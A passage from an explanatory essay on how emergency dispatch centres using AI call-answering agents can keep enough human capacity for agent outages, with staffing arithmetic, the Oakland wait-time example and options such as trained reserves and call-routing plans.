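All four measures need people, and many agencies buy AI because they have too few. Oakland is an example of this shortage. In 2023 over 123,000 of its 911 callers, 40% of the total, waited at least 40 seconds for an answer, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026). One of them, Caitlin Ditta, was bleeding heavily a few weeks after giving birth, and she and her husband dialled repeatedly without reaching anyone.

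If an agent takes work that nobody was available to do, it may not make the centre less resilient. An agency that refused to use one for fear of a rare outage would leave people like Ditta waiting on ordinary days. The conflict begins when the agency uses the time saved to cut jobs.

Suppose one person can handle ten calls an hour by hand, so a centre that receives 100 calls an hour needs ten people. With AI, it needs seven. If the centre cuts three posts and the AI then fails, the remaining seven people can handle at most 70 calls an hour, however well they have practised. The practised team in the earlier example fell to the same level. The centre could return to 100 only when the AI came back or more people arrived.

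Keeping the three posts filled around the clock would take about 13 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If the AI failed for nine hours a year, these staff would keep about 270 calls from being delayed or going unanswered. A budget officer could reasonably reply that the same money would do more good spent on ambulances. Whether it would depends on when the AI fails. A storm that cuts the connection also brings more calls, so the nine hours are likely to include some of the worst of the year.

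Woods gives a reason to expect agencies to cut too much spare capacity. People in many roles make up for a system's weaknesses, but others don't see how much depends on them. Managers under pressure to produce more may therefore remove the capacity that let the system adapt. In a dispatch centre, a telecommunicator's ten free minutes can look like waste while the AI agent is working, even though the centre may need that time when the agent stops.

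A centre doesn't have to keep every post to avoid this. It could keep some former dispatchers trained and on call, or agree to share calls with a distant centre, since neighbouring centres may be hit by the same storm. San Diego's ten-person remote unit for non-emergency calls could serve as a reserve, if its phones don't depend on the same systems as the agent. The centre should also ask which vendors other agencies use, because if every centre in a region relies on the same one, they may all need help at once.

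The agency can also choose where calls go when the agent fails. If all of San Diego's non-emergency calls, up to 75 an hour, went back to the people who answer 911, a fault on the non-emergency line could delay the response to a cardiac arrest. A recorded message could instead tell callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, and otherwise to try again later. Some people with real emergencies would lose a minute, but 911 staff wouldn't have to answer all the non-emergency calls as well.
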